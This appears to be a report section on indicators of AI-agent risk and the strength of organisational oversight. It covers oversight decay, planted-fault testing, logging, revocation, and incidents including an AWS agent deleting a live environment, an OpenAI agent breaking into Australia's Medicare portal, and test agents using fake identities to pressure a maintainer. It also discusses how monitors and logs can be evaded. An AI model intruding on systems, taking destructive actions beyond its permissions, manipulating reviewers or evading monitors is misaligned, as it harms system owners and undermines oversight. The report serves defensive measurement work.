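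After a change, a company can run the old and new versions on the same tasks in an isolated environment and compare their counts. A short trial can miss a rare problem. If a new version acts outside its scope in 1% of tasks, and the tasks are independent, it has a 37% chance of staying within scope for 100 tasks. The company would need about 300 tasks with no such action to be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%. Until the company has enough runs for a new baseline, it should treat its old alarm levels as provisional and keep the new version's permissions narrow.

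## Indicators in how people and agents work together

Risk can rise even if an agent stays the same, because the people who check its work can change. Suppose an agent asks to email a customer list to an outside address and an employee clicks "approve". The log looks the same in three different situations. The employee may have wanted to steal the list and told the agent to send it. The agent may have described the email as a routine report to a supplier, so the employee thought they were approving something else. Or both may have acted in good faith, and the employee approved the request, the fiftieth that day, without reading it.

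Each situation needs its own measurements. To detect misuse, an organisation has to know what the person asked for and whether their job requires it. To detect an agent that misleads or pressures people, it has to compare what the agent told the employee with what the agent did. To detect weak checking, it has to find out whether the employee would have noticed a problem, which a record of approvals can't show. Combining these measurements into one "human risk score" would be a mistake, because a thief and an honest, overworked reviewer could get the same score.

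### How checking weakens

Oversight decay, the gradual weakening of human checking as people come to rely on an agent, often starts with a sensible decision to check less. For *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI. The users checked less when the stakes were low, when they were short of time, and when the tool had done well before. One described examining a system's work at first, then stopping once the system seemed to be doing a good job.

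People then start to check signs of quality instead of the work itself. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes experienced developers who treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. People keep using these shortcuts because they are usually right, but they can allow automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's suggestions even when they are wrong.

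An agent that keeps asking for permission can cause "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying attention to what they are approving. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes how reviewers may then disengage and eventually lose the skills they need to oversee the work, both well before any failure gets through.

Bollinger and colleagues warn that operators lose track of what an agent has done in total and gradually hand over decisions they never meant to give up. Taking those decisions back is hard for someone who is out of practice. Shen and Tamkin ran randomised experiments with developers who were learning a new programming library, and found that using AI impaired their understanding of the library and their ability to read and debug code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites these experiments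 as a warning.

A visible failure can interrupt the process. Another interviewee in Dissanayake and colleagues' study started verifying things again after an AI system cited an article that did not exist, though it is unclear how long such renewed care lasts. The evidence for the different steps also comes from different groups of people, so the order is a reasonable hypothesis but has not been established.

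### Experiments with planted errors

After their interviews, Dissanayake and colleagues ran an experiment in which 36 people completed Python programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was sometimes correct, sometimes contained a silent defect that passed the automatic checks, and sometimes contained a defect that made the checks fail. The researchers recorded where participants looked, what they clicked, how confident they were, and physiological signals such as heart rate variability.

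Participants readily spotted the faulty code when a check failed, but they often missed silent defects while remaining highly confident. Many did check, but they ran generic checks that could not have exposed the defect, or found evidence of it and misread it. An organisation that measured only reviewers' activity or stated confidence would have seen little wrong.

Redesigning an agent's display may not improve human oversight. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three user studies of an agent that operates a computer. With the existing display, which listed the agent's steps, participants missed small errors that had large effects. With a new display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, participants found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve. A company that introduced such a display would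 see review times fall and confidence rise, and could easily mistake these changes for better oversight.

These studies are small and use short tasks. People may check more carefully when they are responsible for a live system, or less carefully after hundreds of reviews with no researchers recording their eye movements.

### Measuring whether people still check

An organisation can look for oversight decay with six indicators. None has a measured likelihood ratio yet, so the organisation should treat them as informed guesses.

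| Indicator | What to record | What would suggest decay | Harmless explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | Requests approved and refused, by agent version | Approvals rise although the agent makes as many errors as before | The agent has improved |
| Time per approval | Time from opening a request to deciding, by task difficulty | Difficult requests take much less time than they used to | The reviewer knows the system better |
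| Share of output inspected | The files, records or sources that reviewers open | Reviewers open less of the high-stakes output | Good automated tests now cover it |
| Planted faults caught | Known faults added to the review queue, and how many reviewers catch | The share caught falls | The newer faults were harder to find |
| Permissions widened after success | New permissions, the reason for each, and any checks removed | Access grows after a good run, without a new test | The agent's job has grown |
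| Unaided explanation | Whether the responsible person can state what the agent did and why | Fewer people can | A colleague holds the knowledge |

A high approval rate alone is ambiguous, because the agent may simply be good. Suppose a reviewer approves 490 of an agent's 500 changes, or 98%. If 2% of the changes are faulty, a perfect reviewer would approve exactly that many. If 10% are faulty, the reviewer has approved at least 40 faulty changes. Only an independent estimate of the agent's error rate can distinguish the two cases.

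The number of approvals can also change when the product changes. Cursor, which sells a coding tool, now offers a mode in which a classifier decides whether certain actions are safe enough to run without asking the user. The company reports that only about 7% of chats in this mode interrupt the user at least once. A customer who switched it on would see far fewer approvals, regardless of any change in users' attention.

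**Time per approval** is useful only for tasks of similar difficulty. Suppose a reviewer takes one minute over easy requests and nine over difficult ones. In January half the requests are easy, so the average is five minutes. In June 90% are easy, so the average falls to 1.8 minutes, although the reviewer is just as careful. A similar effect may explain the finding in *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) that people accept agents' code changes faster, on average, than human-written changes. One explanation it offers is that agents' changes are narrower. Changes from four of the five agents also drew more comments on average, which is evidence against reviewers simply approving them without scrutiny.

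The share of output that reviewers inspect similarly needs to be adjusted for what is at stake and who wrote it. *On Autopilot?* (2026) examined open-source projects and found that most changes made by people working with AI closed without an explicit review. Contributors who did not own the code got their AI-assisted changes approved faster and with less scrutiny than core members did, while the reverse was true for changes written without AI. A company could therefore track inspection separately for people working on unfamiliar code, since they are less likely to notice the agent's mistakes before submitting.

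**Planted faults** are the most direct test of whether reviewers catch errors. The faults should be silent, such as a currency conversion that uses the wrong day's rate, because people already notice code that crashes. The organisation also needs an automatic block to keep any fault that reviewers miss out of live systems. Two reviewers with the same 98% approval rate may differ widely in how many faults they catch, for example if one finds 16 of 20 planted faults and the other finds four.

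Small differences in catch rates mean little, though. If a reviewer catches 12 of 20, their true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 81%. Pooling results across a team is better because the larger sample narrows that range. For a team that catches 120 of 200, the average is the same but the range is about 53% to 67%.

Widening an agent's permissions after a good run is reasonable if the earlier work tested the skills the new permissions require. A hundred correct summaries of customer complaints are poor evidence that an agent should issue refunds. The risk is greatest when an organisation widens access and removes a check in the same month, because the agent can then do more damage and fewer people will see it. Permission records and review records are often kept in separate systems, so an analyst has to compare the dates in both to spot this.

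Bodkin and colleagues propose "comprehension audits" to check whether people at AI laboratories still understand the work their agents do. Independent auditors choose a piece of work and question the people responsible for it at short notice. Those people must explain its design, results and failures without using AI to produce the answers. At least one person must understand each important aspect, though nobody has to explain the inner workings of a language model. If the team fails the audit, the laboratory pauses any release that depends on the work until the team has closed the gap in its understanding.

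Bodkin and colleagues also calculate how many audits are needed. If a quarter of all pieces of work would fail, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If 5% would fail, the same chance requires 90 audits, and 17 audits would all pass about 42% of the time. Passing all 17 is therefore strong evidence against widespread ignorance but much weaker evidence against occasional gaps. The audits have not been tried in practice. Most companies could start with something smaller, such as asking a manager which systems an agent changed last week and how to undo the changes.

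### Automatic approval and interruption

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) provides the best field data on how oversight changes with experience. It examines sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which asks before each action by default but lets users turn on full automatic approval. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval about 20% of the time, and this rose to over 40% by 750 sessions.

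Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions. Anthropic's interpretation is that they had switched from approving each step in advance to watching and stepping in when something went wrong. Without the interruption rate, the previous finding would look like oversight decay.

This is plausible, but interruptions are an imperfect measure of attention. When Anthropic grouped the reasons for them, 32% were to supply missing technical context or corrections, and 17% were because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In another 7%, the user had enough help to carry on alone. Anthropic adds that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more input anyway. Anthropic also sells the product and did not measure how many errors either group missed. The data show that people can approve actions automatically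 and still supervise, but not whether this newer style of supervision catches as many errors.

More worryingly, Anthropic also found that on its wider platform, where customers build their own agents, some form of human involvement was apparent in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex. A model classified the actions and tended to overestimate human involvement, so the true figures may be lower. Approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, so people supervise the most complex tasks least closely, even though errors in those tasks are the hardest to spot.

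An organisation should record automatic approvals and interruptions together. If automatic approvals rise and interruptions fall, the agent may have improved or people may have stopped watching. Deliberately planted faults can help to show which has happened.

### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines what happened to checking throughout a mid-sized business software company. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, and merging it makes the change part of the product. The researchers analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026.

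The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. Some of this rise came from company-wide trends. He and colleagues' main estimate is that each developer's own use of AI was linked to a 1.46-fold increase. The increase came from larger pull requests, so developers were not just splitting their work to meet the target.

The company's total number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of people reviewing them rose to only 1.5 times its earlier level.

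| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review that included a comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |

The percentages understate the change because the total number of pull requests also grew. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were 310 in April 2026. About 11 of the 100 had no human review, compared with about 99 of the 310, so the number without human review rose roughly ninefold. The typical reviewer still wrote about three commented reviews a month, but their approvals without comment roughly doubled. A reviewer may approve without comment after reading carefully and finding nothing wrong, but reviewers with more pull requests to approve have less time to read each one.

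Meanwhile, the usual quality measures hardly changed. The share of pull requests that developers merged drifted down from 91% to 85%, which He and colleagues describe as essentially flat. The share that reverted an earlier change fell slightly. Developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the days after merging AI-written code.

The flat revert rate is reasonable evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. If the company had started shipping large amounts of obviously broken code, people would have reverted more of it. But people revert a change only after someone notices a fault, so the rate doesn't reflect unnoticed defects or code that will be hard to maintain in two years. The total number of reverts can also grow while the rate stays constant, since 10 reverts in 1,000 changes and 31 in 3,100 are both 1%.

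The merge rate is even weaker evidence, because the review process behind it had changed. Reviewers who approved everything without reading it would also produce a high and steady merge rate. A company has to test its reviewers to know whether they still catch faults, and He and colleagues had no results from such a test.

Their data do contain a sign that some reviewers remained engaged. After the target came in, pull requests that the company labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging, and drew about 9% more human comments, than other pull requests of similar size by the same author in the same month. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* found faster merging instead, perhaps partly because the tasks in those projects were narrower. The company gave its developers unlimited AI tools and had many new code repositories, so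 other firms may see smaller gains in output.

Bodkin and colleagues found a similar decline in review in open-source AI projects. By mid-2026, human comments per thousand lines of code had fallen to 36% of their early-2024 level for changes with traces of AI use and to 46% for changes without them. Some changes in the second group were probably made with AI too, but the fall in that group is large enough to suggest that general overload matters as well as people's trust in AI.

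### The AWS outage and the dispute over its cause

Even after an incident, it can be hard to agree on what role a person played. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises the Financial Times' report on the December 2025 outage at AWS, in which the coding agent Kiro deleted a live environment. Four people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that engineers had let Kiro make certain changes. According to the report, Kiro had the same permissions as its operator, and the engineers did not need a second person's approval, which AWS would normally require.

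Amazon rejects this account and blames user error in the form of misconfigured access controls. It says the event affected only Cost Explorer, a tool for analysing AWS spending, in one of its 39 regions, and that no customers enquired about it. It argues that the same misconfigured role could have caused the same problem with any developer tool or manual action. Amazon also told the Financial Times that the engineer had broader permissions than expected and that Kiro asks for authorisation by default. It denies the newspaper's claim that a second event affected AWS.

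Amazon has an interest in clearing its product, and the newspaper relied on anonymous sources, but their explanations are compatible. The misconfigured role allowed the agent to delete the environment, and the agent decided to do it. Amazon is right that a person with that role could have done the same, but this is not evidence that an engineer fixing a routine bug would have chosen to.

A senior AWS employee told the Financial Times that engineers had let the agent resolve an issue without intervention. The engineers may have stopped checking because the agent's earlier work had gone well, which would be oversight decay, or they may never have checked. Records of earlier approvals would help show which. In either case, the agent had its operator's full permissions and no second reviewer, a warning sign that someone could have seen before December. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory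 for access to live systems.

### When a person misuses an agent

Indicators of misuse concern what a person asks an agent to do. Many of the older insider-risk indicators apply again here, because the possible insider is human. An agent does, however, give that person new methods:

- An employee asks an agent for records that the employee's own account cannot open.
- After a refusal, the employee divides the request into smaller parts that look harmless separately, or takes it to an unapproved agent.
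- An employee tells an agent to leave certain actions out of its report or to delete its history.

Rewording a refused request is a weaker sign of risk, because AI systems sometimes refuse reasonable requests and most people would try again in clearer words. As with agents, trying to get the same result another way after a refusal is more informative than repeating the attempt.

To use these indicators, an organisation has to connect each agent's action to the person who asked for it. The poor visibility reported in the US defence bulletin cited by FedScoop suggests that many organisations can't do this.

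Some of the most alarming requests will be legitimate. When Anthropic grouped about a million agent actions by apparent risk, the highest-scoring group involved building hidden ways to steal access keys, disguised as ordinary software features. Anthropic believes many of the highest-scoring groups were security evaluations. A company needs a list of authorised tests, with names and dates, before it treats such a request as evidence against anyone.

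Even then, if misuse is rare, most alarms will flag innocent people, so an alarm may justify a quick look at a work ticket but not an accusation.

### When an agent misleads or pressures a person

In an extreme case of pressure from AISI's July tests, an agent used fake identities to push a software maintainer into approving malicious code. Flattery is a less dramatic problem. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which sycophantic models, which tend to agree with the user, validated people more often than human judges of the same situations did, yet users preferred and trusted these models more. They also cite a study of real conversations with Claude in which users' beliefs, values or actions became less aligned with reality, and the users rated those conversations favourably.

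Satisfaction scores are a bad indicator of undue influence, since they may rise as the problem gets worse. An organisation can instead test the agent, which doesn't require monitoring anyone. It might ask the agent to assess the same budget twice, with the user saying they support it in one version and oppose it in the other. If the agent's assessment follows the user's opinion in 5 of 100 such pairs before an update and 30 after it, the agent has become more sycophantic.

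Logs can supply other signs, such as an agent repeating a request after a clear refusal, inventing a deadline, or discouraging someone from consulting a colleague. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Google DeepMind researchers anticipate attacks that deliberately cause approval fatigue or show reviewers harmless-looking summaries. A detector could look for a burst of trivial approval requests just before a consequential one. Ordinary software installation can produce the same pattern, so an analyst would also need to compare the summary with the action it describes.

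**Emotional reliance** is harder to measure. A person has it when they depend on an agent for comfort or approval so much that they struggle to disagree with it or do without it. Hours of use are a poor indicator, since Anthropic reports that Claude Code users average 20 hours a week with the tool, and many of them are presumably doing their jobs. More relevant signs would be that a person stops asking colleagues for advice, reverses decisions whenever the agent objects, or becomes distressed when it is unavailable.

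An employer can see some of the decision reversals in ordinary work records. It should not search private conversations for signs of loneliness or distress, because that would expose sensitive information about many people to find a few. A voluntary, anonymous questionnaire would give a rougher estimate of how common the problem is, and staff could still ask for help individually.

### Monitoring or surveillance

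Workers could reasonably object that these indicators amount to surveillance. Many of them record how long people spend on a task, what they open and how often they make mistakes, and an employer could use the same figures to rank or dismiss workers. Dissanayake and colleagues tracked the gaze and pulse of volunteers in an experiment. An employer who did this every day would learn a great deal about its staff that has nothing to do with agents. It might learn little about oversight, because no single behaviour in the interviewees' accounts reliably distinguished good checking from bad.

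People who read these indicators may also blame the wrong party. Kürtz (2026), in *Towards Modeling Cybersecurity Behavior of Humans in Organizations*, brings together research on why employees behave securely or insecurely. The factors include skill and motivation, but also time pressure, fatigue, company culture and how easy the tools are to use. In He and colleagues' company, management doubled the output target and the load per reviewer also doubled. Anyone who saw only one reviewer's quick approvals might send that person for training when the team needed more reviewers or fewer requests.

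Aggregating results by team answers much of the objection to measuring oversight decay, because the organisation mainly needs to know whether a team's checks still work. It can report the planted faults each team catches and withhold results for groups below a minimum size. Anthropic's study used a similar rule, leaving out groups of actions that involved too few customers or too few actions. However, such a rule hides rare behaviour, and in a team of three everyone may still guess who missed the fault.

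Limiting what the indicators can be used for protects the measurements as well as the staff. Bodkin and colleagues want failed comprehension audits to have no effect on discipline or performance reviews. Reviewers who fear for their jobs can easily leave a file open for five minutes or add a meaningless comment, which would improve the indicators without improving the checking. Managers may find it hard to ignore an employee's poor score, so it is safer not to give them individual scores.

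Critics of such audits also worry about scapegoating. Madeleine Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system they could not control. Bodkin and colleagues respond that their audits hold the team responsible rather than one person, and cover only work the team was supposed to understand. This answer is fair in principle, but it depends on a laboratory keeping its promise not to retaliate after an audit delays an important release.

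Misuse needs different rules, because an organisation can't use team averages to investigate a suspected theft. It can restrict searches of individuals' records to named risks, require a second person to approve each search, and delete the results when an alarm proves false. It should also keep these searches separate from the data on oversight decay. If investigators can search the planted-fault results for suspects, staff have little reason to believe they won't be blamed for those results.

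An appeal matters most for someone accused by name. Bodkin and colleagues would let a team challenge an audit before a review board, but any restrictions on the work would stay in place until the board decides. An employee suspected of misuse should also be able to see the evidence and explain it to someone other than their manager. The employee may have been running an authorised test or doing a colleague's job that week, or the agent may have opened the file under the employee's name without being asked.

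## Indicators of weak organisational controls

A control is anything an organisation uses to limit what an agent can do or to notice what it has done. Permissions, logs, approval steps and off switches are all controls. So is human review, which can weaken as people come to rely on an agent. A weak control can go unnoticed for months, until an agent does something the control should have stopped. An organisation therefore has to measure its controls directly rather than just wait for incidents.

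### Leading and lagging indicators

Leading indicators change before harm occurs, such as the number of agents with permission to delete live data. Lagging indicators count harm already done, such as the number of databases that agents have deleted. Lagging indicators are hard to dispute, but serious incidents are rare enough that a year without one is weak evidence of safety. A company that averages one serious incident every two years has about a 61% chance of having none in a given year.

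Some measurements are both lagging and leading indicators. The time a company took to discover an incident is a lagging indicator for that incident and a leading indicator for the next one, because monitoring that took weeks to detect one intrusion will probably take weeks to detect another.

A company also has to measure the size of a risk separately from the strength of the control against it. Suppose a monitor looks for agents trying to reach forbidden systems, and it raises 40 true alarms in January and 10 in June. The company also plants 50 forbidden requests in each month to test the monitor, which catches 48 in January and 12 in June. The catch rate has fallen from 96% to 24%, so agents made about 42 real attempts in each month. Alarms fell because the monitor stopped working properly, even though the agents' behaviour had not improved.

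### Seven measurements

The table gives seven measurements that a company can calculate from its own records. A policy exception is temporary permission to break a rule, such as letting an agent change live systems without a second reviewer. These seven indicators, too, are informed guesses, with no measured likelihood ratios.

| Measurement | How to calculate it | How it can look good while the control is weak |
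|---|---|---|
| Share of agents with a named owner | Agents with a current owner ÷ all agents known to be running | The register omits unapproved agents, or the owner has left |
| Permissions granted but unused | Permissions not used in the last 90 days ÷ permissions held | One very broad permission counts as fully used |
| Share of actions logged | Actions in the log ÷ actions taken, according to a separate record | The missing actions all come from the riskiest tool |
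| Age of policy exceptions | Days since someone first approved each open exception; report the median and the oldest | Each renewal restarts the count |
| Unapproved agents found | Agents running without approval, per search | Nobody searched thoroughly |
| Time to revoke access | Time from the decision until the last credential stops working | The count ends when someone closes the ticket, but copied keys still work |
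| Time to discovery and notification | Time from incident to discovery, then from discovery to notice | Incidents that nobody has discovered are left out |

An **ownership** indicator, the share of agents with a named owner, is accurate only if the company's register is complete and up to date. Suppose 190 of the 200 agents in a register have a named owner, or 95%. If a search then finds 50 unapproved agents with no owner, the share falls to 76%. If the owners of 15 registered agents have also left the company, it falls to 70%.

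A company can estimate how many unapproved agents it has missed by searching in two independent ways. Suppose network records reveal 40 agents and spending records reveal 30, with 20 appearing in both, for a total of 50 different agents. The spending search found half of the agents that the network search found, so it probably found about half of all unapproved agents. That puts the total near 60, with about 10 still undiscovered. The estimate will be too low if both searches miss the same agents, such as free ones running on a laptop.

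Manually maintained registers are unlikely to keep up with the number of machine identities, the accounts and keys that software uses to act. *Who Governs the Machine?* (Kurtz and Krawiecka, 2026), which examines how companies manage these identities, reports more than 80 for each human identity in one place and as many as 144 in another. The wide range suggests that there is no settled count.

**Unused permissions** measure excess access, but they need weighting by the damage each could do. An unused permission to delete a live database matters more than 20 unused permissions to read public files. This measure would also have helped little at PocketOS, where the agent had blanket permission to delete. If the agent deleted temporary files every day, that permission would have counted as used.

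Kurtz and Krawiecka favour just-in-time access, in which a system grants a permission for one task and withdraws it when the task ends. This is a sound control, but the agent then holds almost no permissions between tasks, so measuring the permissions it holds is less useful. The agent can still reach everything if the system approves every request automatically, so the company should measure what the agent can obtain on request.

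A company can check its **logging** by running a test task with 200 known actions and counting how many appear in the log, since the log alone doesn't show what it missed. If 188 appear, coverage is 94%. If the missing 12 are all the browser actions in the test, the company has no record of what its agents do on the web. It also needs to know how long it keeps the logs, because a review two months after an incident will find nothing if the system deletes records after 30 days.

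**Revocation** is best measured with drills in which staff withdraw an agent's access and then try every credential it held. The slowest result matters more than the median, because an agent or a thief needs only one credential that still works. If 19 drills take ten minutes each and one takes nine days, the median is ten minutes even though a credential kept working for nine days.

**Discovery time** is the easiest of the seven indicators to misread. *Most companies count AI agents as insiders* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports a survey by the security vendor Trellix of 600 chief information security officers at companies with more than 1,000 employees. They said that detecting an insider incident took about seven hours and responding took another eight. The seven-hour figure is self-reported and covers only incidents that the companies noticed, and 63% of the officers said they could not see well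 enough how employees use AI tools.

A better search can make the figure look worse. Suppose a company has found nine incidents, each within seven hours, and then a review uncovers a tenth that is 54 days old. The average rises from seven hours to almost six days, although the company now knows more. A manager who is rewarded for a low average has a reason not to order the review.

### Means, motive and opportunity

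Companies that develop advanced AI often use new models internally for weeks or months before releasing them. In *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) propose what these companies should report about the risk from internal use. They consider two ways harm could arise: a model acts on its own initiative, or an employee or contractor misuses, steals or tampers with a model. For each, they look for evidence about three factors.

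| | Means: could it cause the harm, and do so covertly? | Motive: is it inclined to? | Opportunity: could it get the chance, undetected? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI acting on its own | Capability benchmarks; tests of AI research and software engineering; contribution to real research; tests of covert reasoning | "Honeypot" tests; reward hacking; studies of the model's internal workings; logs of observed misbehaviour | Internal uses and permissions; monitoring and oversight; security tests; control evaluations |
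| Human insider | Extra help compared with public models; tests of biological, chemical and cyber capabilities; resistance to attempts to bypass safeguards | Staff vetting; records of security violations; insider-risk statistics | Access controls and the number of people at each level; monitoring and logging; preventive mechanisms; defences against manipulation |

A honeypot test gives a model what looks like a chance to misbehave unobserved. Reward hacking means scoring well without doing the intended work, for example by tampering with a test. In a control evaluation, testers have a model try to defeat the safeguards around it.

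The seven measurements mainly concern opportunity, where an ordinary company also has the most influence. It can't easily assess the capabilities or inclinations of a model it buys, but it decides what the model can reach. Delaney and colleagues expect arguments based on limited means to weaken as models improve. They consider arguments based on opportunity strongest when a company regularly tests its own controls by attacking them. In the long run, they expect motive to matter most, because a capable model in wide use will have both means and opportunity.

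Several entries are not yet indicators in the sense used here. "Staff vetting", for instance, describes a procedure without giving a number that could change. The detailed lists are more useful and include the share of known bad behaviours that an AI monitor flags, how often it raises false alarms, how much model-written code goes live without human review, and whether a model can increase its own access.

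Delaney and colleagues also exclude accidental failures, such as a model writing faulty code because the task is too hard. That is reasonable for a report about sabotage and theft, but a company that used the table as its only checklist could overlook accidents. The controls that limit the damage are largely the same for deliberate and accidental failures.

Some of the information covered by the table may need to be kept confidential. Delaney and colleagues recommend sending the details on human insiders to regulators confidentially, because a malicious employee could exploit them. They add that a misbehaving AI system might also read a published report. A company should be equally careful with its own measurements. For example, agents should not have access to a list of tools whose use isn't logged, because it would help anyone planning to avoid detection.

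### A risk tier compared with an updated indicator

Many companies assign each agent a risk tier before they deploy it. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, July 2026) describes a detailed method for this. A user scores an agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, including autonomy, the systems it can reach, the sensitivity of its data and whether its actions are reversible. A single 3, or full autonomy, puts the agent in the high tier. A single 2 puts it in at least the medium tier, so an agent is low risk only if it scores 1 on every dimension.

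This rule prevents a serious hazard from being masked by a low average. In one example, a decision-support system averages only 1.42 but is in the high tier because it handles regulated data. Liu and colleagues also use an average of 1.5 as a boundary between low and medium. Under their rules, this boundary never changes the result, because any agent with an average above 1 has at least one score of 2 or more.

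Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the scores depend heavily on who assigns them. They describe transaction agents as executing purchases and payments, but their example of one scores 1 for "action authority", which the rubric defines as "read-only or advisory". A score of 3, which is reserved for full authority to execute transactions, would move the agent from the medium tier to the high tier.

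Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that a tier is a "static snapshot" that may miss drift. They advise users to repeat the assessment when an agent's capabilities, tools or setting change. This works for changes that someone decides to make, but it won't catch an owner resigning, a log that stops recording after a software update, or an exception that everyone has forgotten.

Suppose an agent is in the high tier in both January and June. Between those months, the share of its actions that are logged falls from 98% to 71%, and the time needed to revoke its access in a drill rises from ten minutes to three days. The tier is still correct because the agent could do as much damage as before. But the company is now much less able to notice or stop that damage, and it can see this only from the updated measurements.

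Tiers are still useful for deciding how strict each limit should be. A company might require revocation within 15 minutes for high-tier agents and within a day for the rest. Delaney and colleagues propose something between a tier and a continuous indicator, in which a developer would update its safety argument within 14 days if the risk from means, motive or opportunity rose. The same deadline would apply after a significant unforeseen incident. The developer would also report every quarter in case many small changes had added up.

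### The Medicare portal incident

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of messages that the Australian government released in November. OpenAI was using the agent internally, without the usual safeguards of its public models, and had asked it to research medical spending. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from one government agency. It then retrieved both public and non-public data from the portal, which is run by another agency, Services Australia. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records or personal information.

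| Date in Australia | Event | Days since access |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI has documented the incident internally by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's security team sees the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The team confirms the flaw, informs the Australian Signals Directorate and takes the portal offline | 88 |
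| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute learn of the incident | 92 |

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese dated the access to 18 June and the notice to 10 September, 84 days later, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*. But when the agent got in on 18 June in the United States, it was already 19 June in Australia, so the delay was 83 days when both dates are given in the same time zone. A one-day error hardly matters here, but it could matter a great deal with a 24-hour reporting deadline.

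**Discovery took 54 days.** *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), a Bot Mutiny blog post, summarises OpenAI's account that it found the activity while reviewing old training and evaluation runs. OpenAI had begun the review because its agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, in July. The review covered billions of runs, according to Information Age. Without the Hugging Face break-in, discovery might have taken much longer.

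OpenAI took another 29 days to notify agencies. It says it wanted to finish investigating so it could give them a detailed account, and accepts that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. It emailed an address for tip-offs from the public, which Services Australia checked once a day, so almost 36 hours passed before the security team saw the message. The team took four more days to confirm the flaw and take the portal offline. According to OpenAI's email, the flaw let an outsider make the server carry out instructions without an account or password. Anyone else who found it during those 88 days could also have used it.

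OpenAI's delays account for most of the elapsed time, but Services Australia could have detected the intrusion on its own server at any point. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Albanese said an investigation would look into why government systems had missed it.

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary committee that the company now watches models in real time during tests, with an alarm for unexpected internet use. Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA a decir* (2026) reports that he said this allowed OpenAI to notify New South Wales of another improper access within 48 hours. That figure should be compared with the 29 days if the 48 hours began at discovery, or with the 83 if they began at access. Either would be a large improvement, but this is a single case and the figure comes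 from the company.

At the same hearing, Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, said his company had reviewed hundreds of millions of conversation records and found no similar cases on Australian sites. How reassuring this is depends on how likely the review was to catch such a case. Anthropic could test this by planting known examples in the records.

### Reporting deadlines

Some rules already limit notification time. Delaney and colleagues note that California's SB 53, a law on advanced AI, gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI allows between 2 and 15 days, depending on severity. OpenAI's notification time of 29 days was longer than any of these limits, but this does not show that it broke either set of rules, because they apply only to certain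 kinds of incident.

Australia may add its own deadline. On 10 November the government announced that AI companies would have to report immediately when their models go rogue, according to CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website*. But the 18 recommendations it accepted only call for officials to consider time-bound reporting, and do not create a duty or set a start date, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026).

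A company can meet a reporting deadline even if its controls are weak. If the deadline runs from discovery, a company that rarely looks for incidents finds few to report and has few deadlines to miss. If the deadline depends on severity, a low rating gives the company more time. Services Australia initially rated the Medicare incident "low" in impact, and Albanese later called it unacceptable.

The company's own categories can have the same effect. Information Age quotes a government staffer's email about news reports that OpenAI would disclose incidents within six business days if they were "ready for disclosure", and within 12 if they needed a minor investigation. An incident that stays under investigation is not ready for disclosure. Anyone judging a company's record should therefore ask when the incident happened, when it was discovered and when the company gave notice, as well as whether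 the company met its deadline.

### Which measurements could have moved earlier

The next comparison relies on hindsight, because it looks for warning signs of incidents that had already happened. It covers the Medicare incident and two earlier cases: AISI's July tests, in which agents attacked targets on the live internet, and the AWS outage.

| Organisation | Weak control | Measurement that might have given a warning |
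|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A review found the agent's activity weeks later | Time to discover a planted violation during training |
| Services Australia | An old portal that accepted commands without a login; a tip-off inbox checked once a day | Age of any exceptions for old systems; time to act on a test email |
| AISI | Open internet access without written limits on its use, and no monitoring designed to watch the runs live | Time to discover a planted violation during a test run |
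| AWS | A role with broader permissions than expected and, reportedly, no second reviewer | Permissions granted but unused; age of any exception to peer review |

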